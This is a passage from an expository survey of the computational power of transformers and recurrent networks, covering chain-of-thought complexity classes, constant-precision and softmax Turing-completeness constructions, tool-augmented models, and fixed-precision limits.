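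The network compares cells with a technique called the layer-norm hash. Suppose the network has a count x at position i only as x/i, together with 1/i. It forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), and layer normalization scales it to length 1. For x = 3, the first two entries are 0.3 and 0.1 at position 10, and 0.15 and 0.05 at position 20, but the scaled vectors are identical. The dot product of two scaled vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so attention can find equal counts at different positions.

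The dot product for the counts x and x + 1 is about 1 − 1/(2x⁴), so telling them apart takes about 4 log x bits. This is still logarithmic in x, but it exceeds the precision of common hardware formats even at small x. In 32-bit floats, the dot product for neighbouring cells rounds to 1 from about cell 64 onwards.

With this technique, a decoder can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens, plus some for the output. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate the decoder by storing only the generated tokens. It recomputes everything else for each new token, which takes little memory because log-precision transformers stay within L. Together, these simulations give

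TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

where CoT(t) is the class of languages that these transformers recognise with t generated tokens, and TIME and SPACE are the classes for Turing machines with limited running time and memory. The transformer can also be simulated in about n² + t² steps, up to logarithmic factors, because each of its n + t passes attends to at most n + t positions.

| Generated tokens | What the transformers can do | Upper limit |
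|---|---|---|
| none | evenly averaging heads can compare counts | uniform TC0 |
| of order log n | no concrete problem known for which the tokens help | L |
| of order n | all regular languages, and everything a Turing machine decides in linear time | context-sensitive languages |
| polynomial in n | everything in P | P |

A transformer that writes a linear number of tokens can track five objects through a sequence of rearrangements, because it can write down the current order after each one. It cannot do this in a single pass for sequences of every length unless TC0 = NC1. With about n² tokens, a transformer can decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. The last row is an exact characterisation, which Merrill and Sabharwal believe was the first to match a type of transformer with a standard complexity class.

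The lower bounds assume saturated attention, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a slightly generalised layer normalization that can act on part of a vector. The upper bounds hold without these assumptions.

Le and colleagues proved that allowing slightly more tokens always lets this model recognise more languages. For any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n and any ε > 0, some languages require more than O(r(n)) tokens but can be recognised with O(r(n)^(1+ε)). For example, the model can recognise more languages with O(n^1.01) tokens than with O(n). The simulations above only show this for O(n⁹) tokens compared with O(n), because converting a transformer to a Turing machine and back raises the number of steps to a higher power.

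The sharper result is proved by padding the input with blank symbols, so that the same computation takes fewer steps relative to the input's length. If going from n to n^1.01 tokens added no computational power, then by padding, going from n^1.01 to n^1.02 would add none either, and so on up to n^9, which contradicts the coarser result. The hard part of the proof is making a transformer ignore the blanks or generate them itself.

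### A queue with numbers of constant size

The simulations described so far need log t bits because the machine's head may return to a cell after any number of steps. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, avoid this with a Post machine, a finite automaton with a queue. At each step, it removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. The queue can hold a Turing machine's tape as a loop, starting with the cell under the head. To replace a 1 with a 0 and move right, the machine removes the 1 from the front and adds a 0 at the back. To move left, it has to move almost every symbol in the queue from the front to the back.

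The transformer's context window serves as the queue. If the window contains the last s tokens, each new token pushes the oldest one out. Every token holds a tape symbol and the machine's state. The transformer generates the next token using only the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. The symbol is always the same distance back, so the transformer never has to compute a cell number. All its weights and activations can have a fixed number of bits, even though a single pass at constant precision stays within AC0.

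Li and Wang prove that constant-size transformers with a window of O(s(n)) tokens decide exactly the problems that a Turing machine can decide with O(s(n)) memory cells, for any non-decreasing function s(n) ≥ n. With a polynomial window, they can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which contains P and is probably larger. This result is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's characterisation of P because only the window is polynomial here, and the transformer may generate exponentially many tokens.

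The position encoding depends on the distance between two tokens and must single out the distance s, so a longer window requires a different encoding. Li and Wang give an explicit formula for the encoding and leave all other parameters unchanged.

The queue is also slow. If the machine uses s = 1,000 cells, one of its steps can take about 1,000 tokens. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to O(s^c) tokens per step, where c can be any positive constant if the number of heads times the number of layers is large enough. For s = 1,000 and c = 0.1, s^c is about 2, although the bound omits a constant factor. The faster construction uses several queues, and its heads attend only to tokens at a fixed set of distances.

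If the simulated machine is universal, a single transformer can run any program in its prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) had already constructed such a transformer with parameters that take a constant number of bits, but Li and Wang list it among the constructions whose precision must grow with the input.

### Softmax attention and counting

All these simulations use hard or saturated attention, which can pick out one token exactly. Softmax attention always gives some weight to the other tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates a counter machine, for which the transformer only has to count tokens, regardless of their positions. Each generated token stands for one of the machine's transitions. If token A raises a counter by 2 and token B lowers it by 1, then after three A's and four B's the counter is at 2.

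The simulation is written in the counting language C-RASP, extended with chain of thought. It can recognise every language over a single symbol that a Turing machine can recognise, but not palindromes, which depend on the order of the symbols. With relative position encodings, the transformer can convert any input string into a number for the counter machine, which makes the construction Turing-complete for all alphabets.

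Each transformer in this model has a fixed number of bits per parameter, but its attention scores grow with the input because they are multiplied by log n. The counts matter more for precision. Among t tokens, changing a count by one changes its share by 1/t, and detecting this takes about log t bits. As in the first construction of Siegelmann and Sontag, a tape with k bits is encoded as a count of up to about 2ᵏ. The transformer needs a similar number of tokens to build up this count, so log t is about k. The numbers therefore need about as many bits as the simulated tape, so the result removes hard attention but does not keep the numbers small.

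Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner, trained on all inputs up to some length, eventually finds a transformer that works at every length. They also trained transformers on arithmetic languages, such as the set of strings whose length is prime, and report that the transformers generalised to longer strings.

### Recurrent networks with growing memory

A recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons and bits is a finite automaton, so it needs memory that can grow to be Turing complete. In 2021, Stephen Chung and Hava Siegelmann proposed memory modules made of neurons with fixed precision. Each module works as a stack, adding neurons when the stack grows and releasing them when it shrinks, so the digits that would fill one long number are spread over many short ones. They proved that a network of 54 neurons with such modules can simulate a universal Turing machine in time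 proportional to the machine's running time.

The extra memory can also be an external tool. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the network as a finite automaton that reads its input and then sends commands to a tool and receives replies. They prove that a tool with finite memory adds nothing to what such networks can compute in principle, because a larger network could do the tool's work itself by tracking the tool's state as well as its own. For a tool with 1,000 possible states, this takes about 10 more bits. A calculator for numbers of at most 64 bits has finite memory, so although it may save a lot of work, a network that uses it still recognises only regular languages.

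The theorem also requires the tool to process the input as a finite automaton would. Without this condition, a tool with one bit of memory could start with its bit set to the answer to an undecidable question about the input. The bit would play the same role as a real-valued weight that encodes the answers.

One unlimited external tape is enough to make a network Turing complete. The network only needs to be able to issue commands to read the current cell, write a symbol, and move one cell left or right. Zubić and colleagues simulate a machine with state set Q and tape alphabet Γ using O(log|Q| + log|Γ|) bits inside the network, and show that a one-layer state-space model whose states contain only 0s and 1s can run this simulation. A network without a tool needs at least 2ⁿ states to compare two strings of n bits, but one small network with a tape can compare them for every n.

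Unlimited memory does not guarantee Turing completeness, because how a machine can access the memory also matters. A finite automaton with a single stack can check nested brackets but cannot simulate every Turing machine, because it must discard the symbols on top to reach deeper ones. Zubić and colleagues leave open what a model can gain from tools that provide more than a finite memory but less than a full tape.

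### One fixed transformer and an agent

Qiao and colleagues prove that no single transformer with fixed finite precision is Turing-complete, however many tokens it generates. This result seems to contradict the constructions for transformers. The transformer in their proof uses softmax and rotary position embeddings, and rounds all its parameters and calculations to a fixed number of decimal places.

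The proof concerns tasks in which repeating part of the input always changes the answer. Arithmetic is an example, because 1+1, 1+1+1, 1+1+1+1 and so on all have different sums. With fixed precision, the position embeddings eventually repeat, and small attention weights round to 0. On long enough inputs, the transformer can no longer distinguish different numbers of repetitions, so it must get some of the sums wrong. The separate results for infinite precision rest on the sensitivity theorem.

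The same paper proves that for every Turing machine, some agent computes the same function. The agent consists of finite-precision transformers that choose and carry out actions, a memory module, and tools that run in linear time. This is consistent with the result of Zubić and colleagues, because a Turing machine is itself a finite controller with an unlimited tape. The transformers only have to apply the machine's finite list of rules correctly, while the memory module serves as the tape.

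The positive and negative results agree once we ask what may grow with the input or the running time:

| Network | Bits per number | What may grow | Turing-complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | of order log t for t steps | tokens, precision | yes |
| Li and Wang | constant | context window, with a new position encoding for each window length | yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | of order log t to compare counts exactly | tokens, precision, attention scores | yes |
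| Chung and Siegelmann | constant | neurons in the memory modules | yes |
| Zubić and colleagues, with a tape | constant | tape | yes |
| Qiao and colleagues, one transformer | constant | tokens only | no |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | constant | external memory | yes |

The single transformer of Qiao and colleagues has enough storage because it can write any number of tokens, but it lacks a reliable way to find a particular token among arbitrarily many. Picking any one of t tokens takes an address of about log t bits. Pérez and colleagues keep this address in the activations, and Li and Wang build a fixed distance into the position encoding. A tape maintains its own head position, so the network never needs to store an address.

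Qiao and colleagues describe most earlier constructions as families of transformers, with a different one for each maximum input length. This is true of Pérez and colleagues' construction only if a longer number format counts as a different transformer, because the weights and the formula for the position values stay the same. It is true of Li and Wang's only if a new position encoding counts as a different transformer. Counting such changes and ignoring them are both reasonable, depending on the purpose. Someone who runs a model in a fixed format cannot lengthen its numbers halfway through a computation, while a theorist may want to know whether one finite description works for every input.

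Deployed models have a fixed context window as well as fixed precision. Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 131,000 tokens of 17 bits each, so its window holds at most about 2.2 million bits, or 280 kilobytes. If the model drops the oldest tokens and always picks the most likely next token, it is a finite automaton. Any computation that needs more memory has to store the rest elsewhere, for example in files that an agent can read and write.
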